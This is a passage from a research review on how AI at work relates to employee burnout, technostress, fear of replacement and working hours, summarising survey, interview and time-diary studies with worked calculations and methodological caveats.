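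Shin and Kim (2026), in *Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness*, surveyed 428 employees of digital platform companies in South Korea on one occasion. Those who saw AI as complementing their own judgement and problem-solving were more engaged. They also felt more competent and influential at work, and more able to ask questions and admit mistakes without being penalised. These feelings statistically accounted for the link between seeing AI this way and engagement.

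The two results are compatible because Shin and Kim asked what people thought of AI, while Wang and Li asked how much they used it. An employee can use a chatbot for most of her work without feeling that it extends her abilities. Engaged employees may also view new tools more favorably. Shin and Kim did not measure burnout.

### Why an earlier measurement does not prove a cause

Cross-lagged analysis is better than a one-off survey because it accounts for how burned out people were at the start. But the standard version, which Wang and Li used, mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person.

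Suppose a woman works in a department that is always short-staffed. Every month she is worn out and relies on AI to get through the work. Her first burnout score is only a rough measure of her usual exhaustion, since she may have answered after a good weekend. Her heavy AI use is further evidence that her department is overstretched, so it helps predict her next burnout score even if AI does her no harm.

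A calculation shows how large this false effect could be. Assume that AI has no effect on burnout and that lasting conditions, such as understaffing, explain the entire link between them. Let burnout scores from the two surveys correlate at 0.85, and let AI use correlate with burnout at 0.29 both times, which is close to what Wang and Li found. An analysis with only these two variables would still give AI use a coefficient of about 0.05:

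(0.29 − 0.85 × 0.29) ÷ (1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.05

The same calculation with Wang and Li's actual correlations gives about 0.06. Their coefficient reaches 0.11 only when they also hold motivation fixed. Chronic understaffing or a similar factor could therefore produce much of the apparent effect, although the calculation doesn't show that it did.

By surveying the same employees three or more times, researchers could test whether a person is more burned out than usual after a month of using AI more than usual. This comparison would remove the influence of constant conditions, such as a permanently understaffed department.

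### Burned-out employees may use AI more

In the main analysis, people with more burnout in the first survey used AI more a month later (0.142). The link between earlier AI use and later burnout was slightly weaker (0.110). Wang and Li suggest that burned-out employees may use AI to keep up with their work despite having little energy, or to avoid tasks that take concentration. A manager would probably want to respond differently to these two motives, but the survey data can't be used to distinguish them.

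In a second version of the analysis, Wang and Li replaced the simple scores for AI use and motivation with estimates based on what the answers to several questions had in common, which removes some random error. The link from burnout to later AI use fell by half, to 0.072, and was no longer significant. The link from AI use to later burnout barely changed, at 0.116.

If burnout does lead to more AI use, and AI use to more burnout, the two could reinforce each other, but only weakly. An employee whose burnout is one standard deviation higher would use AI 0.142 standard deviations more a month later. That extra use would raise her burnout by about 0.016 standard deviations the month after (0.142 × 0.110). This is far too little for a downward spiral, unless the effects are much larger for some people than for the average employee.

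Older research gives some reason to take the reverse link, from strain to AI use, seriously. Guthier and colleagues pooled studies and found that burnout affected job stressors more than stressors affected burnout. AI use may also change when someone is worn out.

### Using AI and struggling with it

In *Insights from the Job Demands–Resources Model*, Chuang, Chiang and Lin (2025) surveyed 600 people who worked with AI in various industries, in three rounds. They separated how much people used AI from how hard they found it, treating AI technostress as a demand, and confidence with AI and the use of generative AI as resources.

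Employees with more AI technostress were more exhausted, had more conflict between work and family, and were less satisfied with their jobs, but they also seemed somewhat more productive. Confidence with AI was associated with more engagement, satisfaction and productivity, and use of generative AI with higher productivity.

Confidence influenced exhaustion less than technostress did. Fang and colleagues report coefficients of 0.33 for technostress and −0.16 for confidence in this survey. At those values, someone whose technostress is one standard deviation above average would need confidence about two standard deviations above average to be no more exhausted than the typical employee. If confidence follows a bell curve, only about one person in 40 is that confident.

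Wang and Li found no clear link between AI use and later exhaustion, so finding AI difficult may exhaust people more than using it a lot. The comparison is rough because the two surveys measured different things in different samples. Exhausted people may also find any new software harder to keep up with, which would inflate the link between technostress and exhaustion.

Kim and Lee's *The mental health implications of artificial intelligence adoption* (2024) also points to the experience of work rather than the presence of AI. They surveyed 416 South Korean professionals in three rounds and found that AI adoption went with more job stress, which in turn went with more burnout. Once the analysis took job stress into account, they found no significant direct link between AI adoption and burnout.

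Employers may be able to introduce AI safely if they keep stress down. Alternatively, companies under competitive pressure may both adopt AI and put more stress on their staff. Three rounds of surveys can't distinguish between these explanations unless researchers measure burnout in more than one round.

Thorpe, Bean and Krieg surveyed 197 Australian workers once and found no significant direct link between generative AI use and burnout. This is limited evidence of safety because the sample was too small to reliably detect a weak link. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. The survey would very probably have detected a correlation of 0.29, as in Wang and Li's first survey, but would usually have missed one of 0.11.

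In *The impact of challenge and hindrance demands on work-related burnout*, Zuo, Sun and Wei (2026) found a correlation of 0.11 between AI use and burnout among 442 employees of technology companies in Beijing, who were surveyed once, in the winter of 2023–24. Burnout was much more strongly correlated with ordinary job demands, at 0.49 for challenge demands, such as a large number of projects, and 0.57 for hindrance demands, such as a career that seems to have stalled. Some of this is probably overlap, because the questions asked how *stressful* people found each feature of the job, and people who are worn out tend to find most things stressful. Even so, AI use seems to be a weak indicator of who is burned out compared with workload and frustration.

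### Which surveys test buffering

Feng and colleagues' survey of developers did not test buffering, and neither did the surveys by Wang and Li and by Shin and Kim. The surveys that did test it differed in the resources and links they examined.

| People surveyed | Possible buffer | Link it might weaken | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 South Korean professionals | Confidence with AI | From AI adoption, through job stress, to burnout | Yes |
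| 600 AI users | Confidence with AI | From AI technostress to its negative effects | No |
| 600 AI users | Use of generative AI | From AI technostress to its negative effects | Yes |
| 290 Taiwanese teachers | Transformational leadership | From AI technostress to loneliness | No |
| 290 Taiwanese teachers | Transformational leadership | From loneliness to reduced effort | Yes |
| 442 Beijing technology employees | AI use | From burnout to poorer job performance | Yes |
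| 442 Beijing technology employees | AI use | From hindrance demands to poorer job performance | No |

Only the first four rows concern strain. The tests in the other three cover whether the possible buffer protects people's work, but not whether it makes them feel better.

### Confidence with AI

Kim and Lee found that confidence with AI buffered strain, while Chuang and colleagues found that it did not. The results may differ because Kim and Lee looked at what happens when AI arrives, when a confident employee may see little to worry about, whereas Chuang and colleagues looked at what happens to people who already find AI stressful. Few of those people are likely to be very confident with AI, so buffering would be hard to detect even if it exists.

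*Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Technostress in Staff Radiologists*, a much smaller study of 71 doctors and researchers, doesn't resolve the disagreement. Those who were more accepting of AI had less technostress. Among people with less confidence in their own abilities, acceptance depended more on how they perceived AI. But confidence made no significant difference to the path from perceptions through acceptance to technostress. With so few people, only a very strong effect would have been significant.

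Low confidence in using AI may also be partly a result of burnout. *Techno-stress and teaching innovation among university teachers in the intelligent era* argues that burned-out teachers use their energy to get through their daily teaching and have little left for learning about AI, so they feel less able to use it. If so, low confidence can be a symptom of strain, which a training course alone would not address.

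It is less obvious why generative AI should soften the harm from technostress, when it also causes technostress for many people. Perhaps it helps users with tasks they find difficult, such as understanding an unfamiliar system. It is also possible that people who found it unhelpful had stopped using it, leaving mostly users who coped well.

Klonek and Parker (2025), in *Does AI at Work Increase Stress?*, studied work with AI as a form of teamwork. They used a language model to rate more than 2,700 tweets and checked its ratings against those of human readers. Tweets that described AI as having more control over the work expressed more stress. This link was weaker where people and AI worked well together during a task and where the interpersonal side of the collaboration went well. Planning together did not weaken it.

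This is indirect evidence of buffering. A cheerful tweet may get high ratings for teamwork and low ones for stress simply because its author was in a good mood. People also tend to post about unusually good or bad experiences, which may exaggerate the contrast.

### Loneliness and leadership

Liu and colleagues found a link between teachers' technostress and loneliness and tested whether a good leader could break it. They surveyed 290 teachers in October and November 2023 at Taiwanese public schools, which had been promoting ChatGPT through training workshops. Technostress and loneliness had a correlation of 0.52, which is strong for a survey of this kind.

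Liu and colleagues propose that teachers who struggle with AI save energy by cutting back on informal contact with coworkers. The reverse is just as plausible, since a teacher with no friends at work has nobody to ask when ChatGPT gives her a strange answer, and so finds it harder to use. The survey took place only once, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

Liu and colleagues measured transformational leadership, in which a leader sets out a vision of the future, leads by example, encourages people to rethink old problems and coaches them individually. They expected this to help because such a leader could present AI as a chance to grow.

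The results do not support the idea that higher-rated leaders weakened the link between technostress and loneliness among their staff. Under leaders whom teachers rated one standard deviation below average, each extra point of technostress on the five-point scale went with 0.56 more points of loneliness. Under leaders rated one standard deviation above average, it went with 0.76 more, but the difference was not significant.

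One possible reason is that most of the technostress questions concern a lack of knowledge about ChatGPT or a lack of time to learn it, and an inspiring head teacher doesn't give teachers more time. Earlier research also found buffering more likely when the help matches the kind of demand. A free afternoon for learning or a colleague who knows the tool might help these teachers more, although Liu and colleagues did not test either.

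Good leadership weakened the link between loneliness and reduced effort. Each extra point of loneliness went with 0.16 points less effort under leaders rated one standard deviation below average, but 0.06 points less under those rated one standard deviation above. Teachers under inspiring leaders seemed to keep working hard when they were lonely. That helps their pupils and school, but it may not help the teachers, since strain can build up when effort continues without relief.

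### AI use and performance under burnout

The same concern applies to the survey of Beijing technology companies. Zuo and colleagues treated AI use as a resource and tested whether it protected employees' self-rated performance. Among employees whose AI use was one standard deviation below average, performance fell by 0.66 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of burnout, compared with 0.16 among those whose use was one standard deviation above average.

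Heavy AI users also seemed to benefit more from challenge demands. Their performance rose by 0.48 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of these demands, compared with 0.11 for light users. AI use made no difference to the harm from hindrance demands, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the nature of those demands. A chatbot can draft a report faster, but it can't settle who is responsible for the report or resolve a conflict between two departments.

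They did not test whether AI use weakened the link between demands and burnout, which matters most for employees' health. Both kinds of demand were still associated with more burnout, including the challenges that heavy users seemed to handle productively. If AI sustains the performance of people who are burned out, their employers will get less warning that something is wrong.

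## Employees who fear for their jobs and skills

AI can also strain people who have never used it. A payroll clerk who reads that companies are automating payroll may sleep badly even though her own tasks have not changed. A survey that measures only how much people use AI would count her as unaffected.

In the job demands–resources model, job insecurity is a demand because worrying takes energy even when the work stays the same. Unlike checking AI drafts, worrying doesn't stop after work. Besides the fear of dismissal, job insecurity includes the fear that a promotion will never come, or that AI now does the tasks from which people would have learned their trade.

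Researchers usually measure the fear of being replaced by AI as "AI awareness", although the measure doesn't test what people know about AI. The questionnaires ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I think AI could replace my job". A clerk who knows little about AI but expects to be replaced therefore scores higher than an engineer who knows a lot about it and feels safe.

### From AI awareness to exhaustion

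For *Association Between AI Awareness and Emotional Exhaustion*, Zheng and Zhang (2025) surveyed 303 employees of private companies in China in August 2024. They asked about AI awareness, exhaustion, job insecurity and how much work interfered with family life, but not about AI use. Each one-unit increase in AI awareness was associated with a 0.648-unit increase in exhaustion, a much stronger link than most surveys find between AI use and exhaustion.

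Zheng and Zhang split this link into several routes. Someone who fears replacement may feel less secure in her job, which is tiring in itself. She may also bring work home, for example by studying in the evening to stay employable. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives its size:

| Route from AI awareness to exhaustion | Calculation | Size | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through job insecurity | 0.655 × 0.341 | 0.223 | 34.4% |
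| Through work intruding on family life | 0.413 × 0.381 | 0.157 | 24.2% |
| Through job insecurity, then work intruding on family life | 0.655 × 0.436 × 0.381 | 0.109 | 16.8% |
| Through none of these | | 0.159 | 24.5% |

Job insecurity accounts for just over half of the link, but the survey took place only once, so the order of events is assumed. The order could be reversed, since exhausted people may feel easier to replace. The questions also overlap. Someone who agrees that AI could replace her job will probably also agree that she is anxious about losing it, so the coefficient of 0.655 partly reflects two measures of the same worry. Zheng and Zhang tested for common-method bias and found no serious problem, but their test detects only severe cases.

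Fang and colleagues include two other surveys with the same general pattern, in which employees with more AI awareness had more burnout. One covered 432 Chinese hotel employees, and the other, by Wang and Zhou (2025), covered 434 Chinese university teachers. Among the teachers, how much support they thought they had from the university and how committed they were to it accounted for part of the link.

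One reading is that a lecturer who expects AI to take over her courses concludes that the university doesn't value her, becomes less attached to it and burns out. Fear would then add a demand and also weaken a job resource, her sense that her employer supports her. A burned-out lecturer may also judge her university more harshly for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Using AI and fearing it

The two kinds of strain can occur together, since people who use AI every day see what it can do. Liu, Li and Li (2026) surveyed 424 employees of 20 organisations in Kunming, China, for *The impact of generative AI use on employees’ psychological distress*. Most were women aged 36 to 45 in non-managerial jobs. The outcome was psychological distress, which covers symptoms such as anxiety, tension, poor sleep and loss of confidence.

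Employees who used generative AI more felt less secure in their jobs (standardised coefficient 0.284) and lonelier at work (0.322). Distress was only weakly linked to job insecurity (0.122) but much more strongly linked to loneliness (0.461). The indirect link between AI use and distress was therefore about four times as large through loneliness (0.148) as through job insecurity (0.035). Among these employees, fear for their jobs explains little of the connection between AI use and distress.

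The simple correlation between AI use and distress was also only 0.087, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard in a sample of this size. The two routes together predict a correlation about twice as strong (0.183). AI use may reduce distress in ways the model leaves out, such as by saving people time, and this could partly cancel the harm. The model also did not fit the answers especially well. One measure of the mismatch was 0.111, and the researchers' own guideline was to stay below 0.08.

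Liu and colleagues found that information literacy, the ability to find, judge and use information, weakened the link between AI use and job insecurity. Each extra point of AI use went with 0.318 points more insecurity among employees with low information literacy and 0.140 points more among those with high literacy. The resulting difference in distress was very small, with corresponding figures of 0.030 and 0.013 points on a four-point scale.

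The link between AI use and loneliness was nearly three times as strong among employees who worried a lot about ethical issues with AI, such as privacy and unclear responsibility for its output, as among those who worried little. Liu and colleagues suggest that worried employees talk less to coworkers or hide what they do with AI.

### Fifteen young professionals

People at the start of their careers seem to have the most to fear, because AI can do many entry-level tasks. For a German study, *Technostress and generative AI in the workplace*, Högemann, Hein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 of them, aged 26 to 35, who had at most five years' experience and worked in research and development, IT, finance or marketing. The researchers judged from each interview which of the five technostress creators the person experienced.

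| Creator | Yes | Neutral | No | What some interviewees described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-insecurity | 0 | 2 | 13 | Doubting their skills after reading that AI might replace programmers |
| Techno-uncertainty | 4 | 4 | 7 | A supposedly better model every two weeks |
| Techno-overload | 5 | 4 | 6 | Faster work leading to more assignments |
| Techno-complexity | 5 | 2 | 8 | Needing to know how a model was trained before using it in medical research |
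| Techno-invasion | 4 | 4 | 7 | Learning about AI in the evening because there was no time at work |

None of the interviewees felt directly threatened with replacement. They expected their jobs to change but thought AI lacked context, judgement and emotional understanding. One auditor was sure it would never replace an auditor's work. None of the five marketing staff felt pressure from techno-uncertainty, techno-complexity or techno-invasion, and several found AI a relief. Researchers and IT staff reported most of the strain from keeping up.

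The reassuring result on jobs depends partly on who took part. Högemann and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks, in organisations that were trying out or using generative AI. All of them had work, so the study could not include graduates who failed to find a first job because software now does that work. AI has improved a great deal since the interviews, and the auditor might be less certain today.

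The interviewees also had worries that the five technostress creators don't cover. A marketer no longer knew when an idea was really his. Several interviewees wanted clear rules on what they could put into a chatbot. One said his employer had no guidelines, and another worried about colleagues using private accounts for official work. Unclear rules were also a problem at the Danish software company. This problem is among the easier ones to fix, since an employer can write down which tools and data staff may use.

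### Learning less because the tool works

Fear of one's skills becoming obsolete may be more common than fear of losing one's job. Liu and colleagues cite a survey by the Tencent Research Institute in China in which 77% of respondents were at least moderately anxious that their skills would become obsolete and 70% worried about losing their jobs.

Some of Högemann and colleagues' interviewees thought they were already losing skills or failing to acquire them. One researcher said he would have learned much more programming without generative AI, and would worry if the tools suddenly vanished. Another said, "I have definitely gotten worse." A marketer felt her creativity was shrinking a little because she no longer had to think things through. Another marketer described people without statistical training who paste a table into ChatGPT, ask it to run a test and accept the result.

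This fear arises because the technology is easy to use, unlike techno-complexity, in which people feel that their skills fall short of what the technology requires. An employee may finish more work than ever and still feel that she isn't becoming the professional she meant to be. Software engineers who missed writing their own code felt something similar about skills they had already mastered.

It is hard to tell from interviews whether people have become less skilled. The first researcher thought he had exchanged one set of skills for another by learning to work with AI. He may be right, though employees can't easily judge how good they would have become without the tool. The belief that one has lost skills matters for strain even if it is wrong, because people who doubt their ability have lost a personal resource.

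### Mathematicians who may leave

Young mathematicians are far more pessimistic than the young professionals. In autumn 2026, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, began collecting their fellow students' views for a letter to their department. According to DeepTech, a Chinese technology publisher, the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 universities and received 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

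Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that about 70% of young mathematicians surveyed said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% had become more likely to. 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get a post that could become permanent.

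The 70% includes everyone who had become less likely to stay, whether their chance of staying fell from 80% to 75% or they had given up. The 8% who had decided to change their plans and the 56% who were undecided better indicate how far the fear had gone. The question also combines two reasons for leaving. A student may fear being replaced in the usual sense, expecting that no university will hire her, or she may no longer want the job if AI proves the theorems.

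Fear of AI did not keep these mathematicians from using it. Among those who described their use, 85% searched the literature with AI and 54% used it to prove specific results. More than half of the users disliked using it for research, yet over 60% of them paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents, some 45 people, spent $200 a month from modest stipends on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear that others would publish first. This fear is close to techno-insecurity in its original sense, in which the threat is a colleague who has mastered the technology.

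Some respondents had also stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague used AI to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the respondent's group was still studying and came back with an AI-generated proof. If such secrecy spreads, mathematicians will lose the help of people who understand their work, a job resource they now need more than before.

The survey did not measure burnout or anxiety with a standard scale. Most respondents were in the United States, and the organisers acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent mathematicians as a whole. Participation was also voluntary, and people upset about AI had more reason to respond. But a survey today might well find more pessimism. After the responses were collected, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used the company's Claude model to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in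 November, solving a problem that had been open for 167 years.

### Does the fear match the risk?

Part of the contrast between the two groups probably comes from their different situations. An auditor's employer pays for a signature, a relationship with a client and someone to hold responsible. A young mathematician's career has depended mainly on published theorems, which AI can now produce. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that AI can generate a decent result within an hour, sometimes with no human help. It is then much harder to judge people by the list of papers they submit.

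Etingof and Gerovitch, who work in MIT's mathematics department, don't expect mathematicians to become obsolete. They propose that universities judge candidates more by their talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. If universities did so, a student could lose the advantage of a long publication list, and her fear for her job prospects would be justified even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

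In other jobs, fear of AI matches exposure to it less closely. In Zheng and Zhang's survey, employees with less education and lower pay had more AI awareness. Yet Högemann and colleagues cite studies that predict the greatest disruption in finance, marketing, research and IT, where many employees have degrees. Their own interviewees in these fields were calm. The less educated employees may be worrying about something else, such as how hard it would be to find another job. Fang and colleagues also include a German survey of about 20,000 workers per wave, in which those exposed to AI or robots were no more stressed than others.

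Current hiring figures cannot show whether a particular person's fear is reasonable. A doctoral student, for example, is making decisions now about a job market she will enter in several years. Fear can also harm people before they lose a job. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people who felt insecure in their jobs for a long time had more depressive symptoms and poorer health than those with stable employment.

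### A proposed "AI replacement dysfunction"

*Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* (2025), a paper in the medical journal *Cureus*, proposes a new clinical condition for the distress of people who have lost their jobs to AI or are threatened with losing them. Its lead authors were Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist, and Stephanie McNamara, then a second-year psychology student, both at the University of Florida. According to the *Cureus* blog, they developed the idea after noticing a rise in AI-related layoffs in 2025.

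They list symptoms including anxiety, insomnia, depression and confusion about one's identity. They suggest ways to screen for the condition and to treat it, such as narrative therapy, in which patients rework the story they tell about their lives. According to Futurism, they think the symptoms can appear in people with no other psychiatric disorder. Naming the condition could prompt doctors to ask patients with insomnia about their work.

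The paper, however, is a conceptual framework with no study of patients, and the condition is so far a hypothesis. The University of Florida's headline, *UF researchers identify mental health effects of AI-driven job insecurity* (2026), could suggest otherwise.

There are good reasons not to treat distress about losing work to AI as a separate disorder. Anxiety, insomnia and depression are common after any threat to someone's livelihood, including a factory closure. Psychiatrists can already diagnose adjustment disorder in people whose reaction to an identifiable event is unusually severe or disabling. To justify a new diagnosis, researchers would have to show that people threatened by AI have different symptoms, recover differently or need different treatment from people threatened by a closure. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

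The definition is also very wide. A worker who fears losing her job and one who has lost it have different problems, since the second needs an income. Interviewed for *Can AI use harm workers' mental health?* (Wilson, 2026), McNamara also spoke of overload from checking AI output, eroding skills and anxiety about depending on the tools. A condition that includes these strains of using AI as well as unemployment could apply to almost anyone with an office job.

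A diagnosis also places the problem in the patient, even when she is right to expect to lose her job. Therapy can help her cope, but it doesn't make the job safer. McNamara and Thornton partly anticipate this objection by urging clinicians to press for changes in institutions and policy. Even so, Craig Brod also called technostress a disease, and later researchers made progress on it without needing to call it one.

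### Training, candour and job guarantees

There is little evidence for any of the three obvious ways employers could reduce this fear. Fang and colleagues found only limited experimental evidence on organisational support and transparency, so most of what researchers know comes from surveys.

Training has the most research support. Fang and colleagues include a survey of 320 healthcare and IT workers in which training and feedback were associated with better well-being. In the Kunming survey, the link between AI use and job insecurity was weaker among employees with more information literacy. But these employees were slightly more insecure about their jobs on average (correlation 0.304), perhaps because they also used AI more. Liu and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people who know more about AI may see unemployment as a greater risk. A course that shows employees how capable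 the software is could therefore frighten them. Teaching them to judge and correct its output seems more promising, though no trial has compared the two approaches.

Zheng and Zhang recommend candid communication but did not test it. The nearest evidence is a 2020 study, described by Fang and colleagues, in which the link between awareness of job-automating technology and job insecurity was stronger in organisations with an authoritarian culture. Staff there may have less chance to ask what management intends. Candour can also confirm the threat. If an employer announces that a department will close in 18 months, this removes the uncertainty and gives people time to prepare, but it may well make them more anxious.

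Researchers also disagree about the stage at which support would help. *AI anxiety and teacher innovative intentions* proposes that a teacher who can count on training, reassurance and tolerance of mistakes should find AI manageable, so her anxiety is less likely to turn into burnout. *The Association between Artificial Intelligence Awareness and Employee Depression* places the effect of support later, between exhaustion and depression. A school would therefore offer support when it announces the new software if it accepted the first account, or once staff are worn out if it accepted the second. Older research on buffering gives reason to doubt that either effect would be large.

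Job guarantees would address the fear most directly, but no published study seems to have tested whether they reduce strain from AI. Zheng and Zhang's figures give a rough upper limit on the reduction. If the routes in their table were causal, and a guarantee completely broke the link between AI awareness and job insecurity, the effect of AI awareness on exhaustion would fall by about half, from 0.648 to 0.316. The true reduction would almost certainly be smaller, because the survey probably exaggerates the link and employees may not believe the guarantee.

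An employer could test whether a job guarantee helps by offering one for two years in some randomly chosen departments before introducing AI in all of them. Even if it helped, it would not address the fear of losing skills. The researcher who thought he would have learned more programming without AI lacked practice and was not worried about being replaced.

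## Working hours and health in AI-exposed occupations

Most employees in the surveys so far knew they were being asked about AI, which may have led some to blame it for strain that had other causes. Time diaries, official wage records and general health surveys largely avoid this problem because they are collected for other purposes. They also cover far more people than any study of one workplace. However, most do not record who uses AI, so economists instead estimate how much AI could affect each occupation and compare occupations.

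### How economists score exposure to AI

An exposure score rates how closely the tasks in an occupation match what AI can do. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, calculated theirs in four steps:

1. They took task lists for about 950 occupations from O*NET, a database of the US Department of Labor.
2. They selected about 9,000 of the most cited AI patents granted between 2000 and 2023.
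3. They had one of OpenAI's GPT models rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each patent matched each occupation's tasks that year.
4. They added up each occupation's ratings over five years and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100.

Computer and information systems managers ranked near the top for AI exposure, and barbers and meat packers near the bottom. To study ChatGPT's release, the researchers used another team's score, based on whether people could do a job's tasks more effectively with ChatGPT.

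Economists compare changes in hours or health between more and less exposed occupations, using the same difference-in-differences method as the large study of AI scribes. Suppose the working week of analysts, the more exposed group, rose from 36 hours to 38 over a year, while that of barbers fell from 36 to 35. The estimated effect of exposure would be three hours, the analysts' two-hour increase plus the barbers' one-hour decrease. But barbers may have worked less for reasons unrelated to AI. The method is reliable only if hours in both occupations would have changed by the same amount without AI.

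Exposure scores also describe an occupation's tasks, not whether workers use AI. An accountant whose employer bans chatbots gets the same score as one whose employer provides a chatbot and training. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work, compared with 93% where employers encouraged their use, supplied one and offered training.

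Looking only at exposure can mislead researchers about the effects of AI. Employment of young workers has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but the share of young workers fell no more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that did not. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or the decline may have other causes.

### Longer days in American time diaries

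Respondents to the American Time Use Survey account for one day in 15-minute intervals, including work at home that an employer might never record. Jiang and colleagues analysed the diaries of 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023, leaving out the technology sector because it produces AI. The average respondent worked 35.2 hours a week.

Researchers compared occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of AI exposure. Over the whole period, people in the more exposed occupations worked 2.25 hours more a week and had 1.55 hours less leisure. But occupations differ in hours for many reasons besides AI exposure, as when managers work longer than barbers. When the researchers tracked how each occupation's hours changed as its exposure changed, the difference in work shrank to 1.15 hours a week.

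The estimate for ChatGPT is much larger. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly working time in the more exposed occupations rose by 3.75 hours relative to the less exposed ones, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours.

ChatGPT is unlikely to account for all of this. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26.4% of employed Americans had used generative AI at work by late 2024. Even if the share of users in 2023 had been 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, each of those extra users would have had to work 12.5 hours more a week to produce the whole 3.75-hour difference (3.75 ÷ 0.30). Their colleagues may also have worked longer to keep up, but probably not by that much in the first year.

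Remote work is another possible cause, since many highly exposed jobs can be done from home. *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?* (Pabilonia and Vernon, 2025) uses the same diaries to study it. The 1.15-hour figure is probably a better guide to the effect of AI than the 3.75-hour figure, although it covers two decades of older AI and only one year of ChatGPT.

Over the whole period, time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling fell with exposure, while time spent on television, games and other screens barely changed. Jiang and colleagues cite research that links leisure away from screens with better recovery from work.

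### Why more productive people might work longer

Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours with a standard economic model in which an employer can't fully observe a worker's effort. In this model, three channels could lengthen hours, and they can be described in terms of job demands and resources. The figures again compare occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of a ranking.

| Channel | What the diaries show | Demands and resources |
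|---|---|---|
| AI raises output per hour | 2.8 more hours a week where AI mostly complements people's work | A resource that leads to higher demands |
| AI makes monitoring easier | 2.2 more hours after 2020 in jobs that can be done remotely and that AI can monitor well | Higher demands and less autonomy |
| Workers have little bargaining power | The increase in hours is 0.75 to 2.9 hours smaller where employers compete harder for staff | Workers can't hold on to the relief that AI brings |

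The first channel resembles the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that more efficient engines would increase the use of coal, because each ton would be worth more. Similarly, if a consultant can write a proposal in half the time, her firm may want three times as many. Hourly pay was also higher where AI complemented people's work, so some workers may have welcomed the extra hours.

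Monitoring is more worrying because it adds a demand and takes away a resource. Software that tracks activity lets an employer notice when employees slow down, so they can no longer choose to do so for an afternoon. Self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such increase in hours. This supports the monitoring explanation, but they made up only about a tenth of respondents, so a modest effect might have gone undetected.

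Bargaining power partly determines who keeps the time that AI saves. A nurse with three job offers can refuse an extra shift more easily than one in a town with a single hospital. Psychologists who use the job demands–resources model rarely measure bargaining power because they study conditions within the job, not workers' other job offers. Those offers may affect a nurse's workload more than any training course.

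Jiang and colleagues also found that firms whose staff were more exposed to AI had higher profits relative to their assets and higher sales per employee. On the review site Glassdoor, employees in more exposed occupations earned more but rated their jobs slightly lower, by 0.026 points on a five-point scale. Complaints about surveillance were about 9% more common, but complaints about the risk of losing one's job were not. The fall in ratings is tiny, but one would expect ratings to rise if people were getting both higher pay and an easier life.

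### German workers before generative AI

In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) used a German survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 2000 and 2020. They found no sizeable harm to the wellbeing or mental health of workers in AI-exposed occupations. If anything, these workers' health and their satisfaction with it improved, perhaps because their jobs had become less physically demanding.

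An earlier version of the research, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023), was less reassuring. The researchers based their exposure score on employees' reports in 2020 of how often they used digital systems that process things such as speech, images or text. They classed an occupation as exposed if weekly use was more common in it than in the median occupation. They assigned each of about 16,000 people to the person's first recorded occupation, so that nobody counted as exposed because of a later career change.

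After 2015, when German firms began to adopt AI more quickly, AI-exposed workers' life satisfaction fell by 0.04 standard deviations and their job satisfaction by 0.05, relative to other workers. The fall in life satisfaction was about 13% as large as the drop associated with unemployment. Exposed workers also worried more about their job security and finances. Their anxiety, depression and general mental health did not change significantly.

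The two versions agree on mental health but differ on satisfaction, perhaps partly because of how exposure was measured. The drop in satisfaction in the earlier version seems to reflect workers' expectations about AI more than their daily use of it. Only about 10% of German firms used AI even in 2021, so many workers classed as exposed probably had little contact with it.

The German data end two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show whether generative AI harms health. The physical benefit is also unlikely to extend to generative AI, since a chatbot that drafts emails doesn't reduce physical work. The earlier version covers only people who entered the workforce before 2000, which leaves out the young workers who may be most at risk from AI.

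### What happened to the time saved in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard identified AI users through a Danish survey rather than an exposure score. They linked the answers to official monthly records of hours and earnings up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations before and after ChatGPT's release.

Neither hours nor earnings changed. The estimates rule out average effects above 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. Earnings did not change even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

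Of the chatbot users, 85% said they had moved the time they saved to other work tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The figures add up to more than 100% because people could do more than one of these.

AI also created work, including for people who didn't use it. Chatbots led 8% of users to take on entirely new tasks where employers did nothing to promote them, and about 18% where employers did. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it, so for them AI was purely a job demand.

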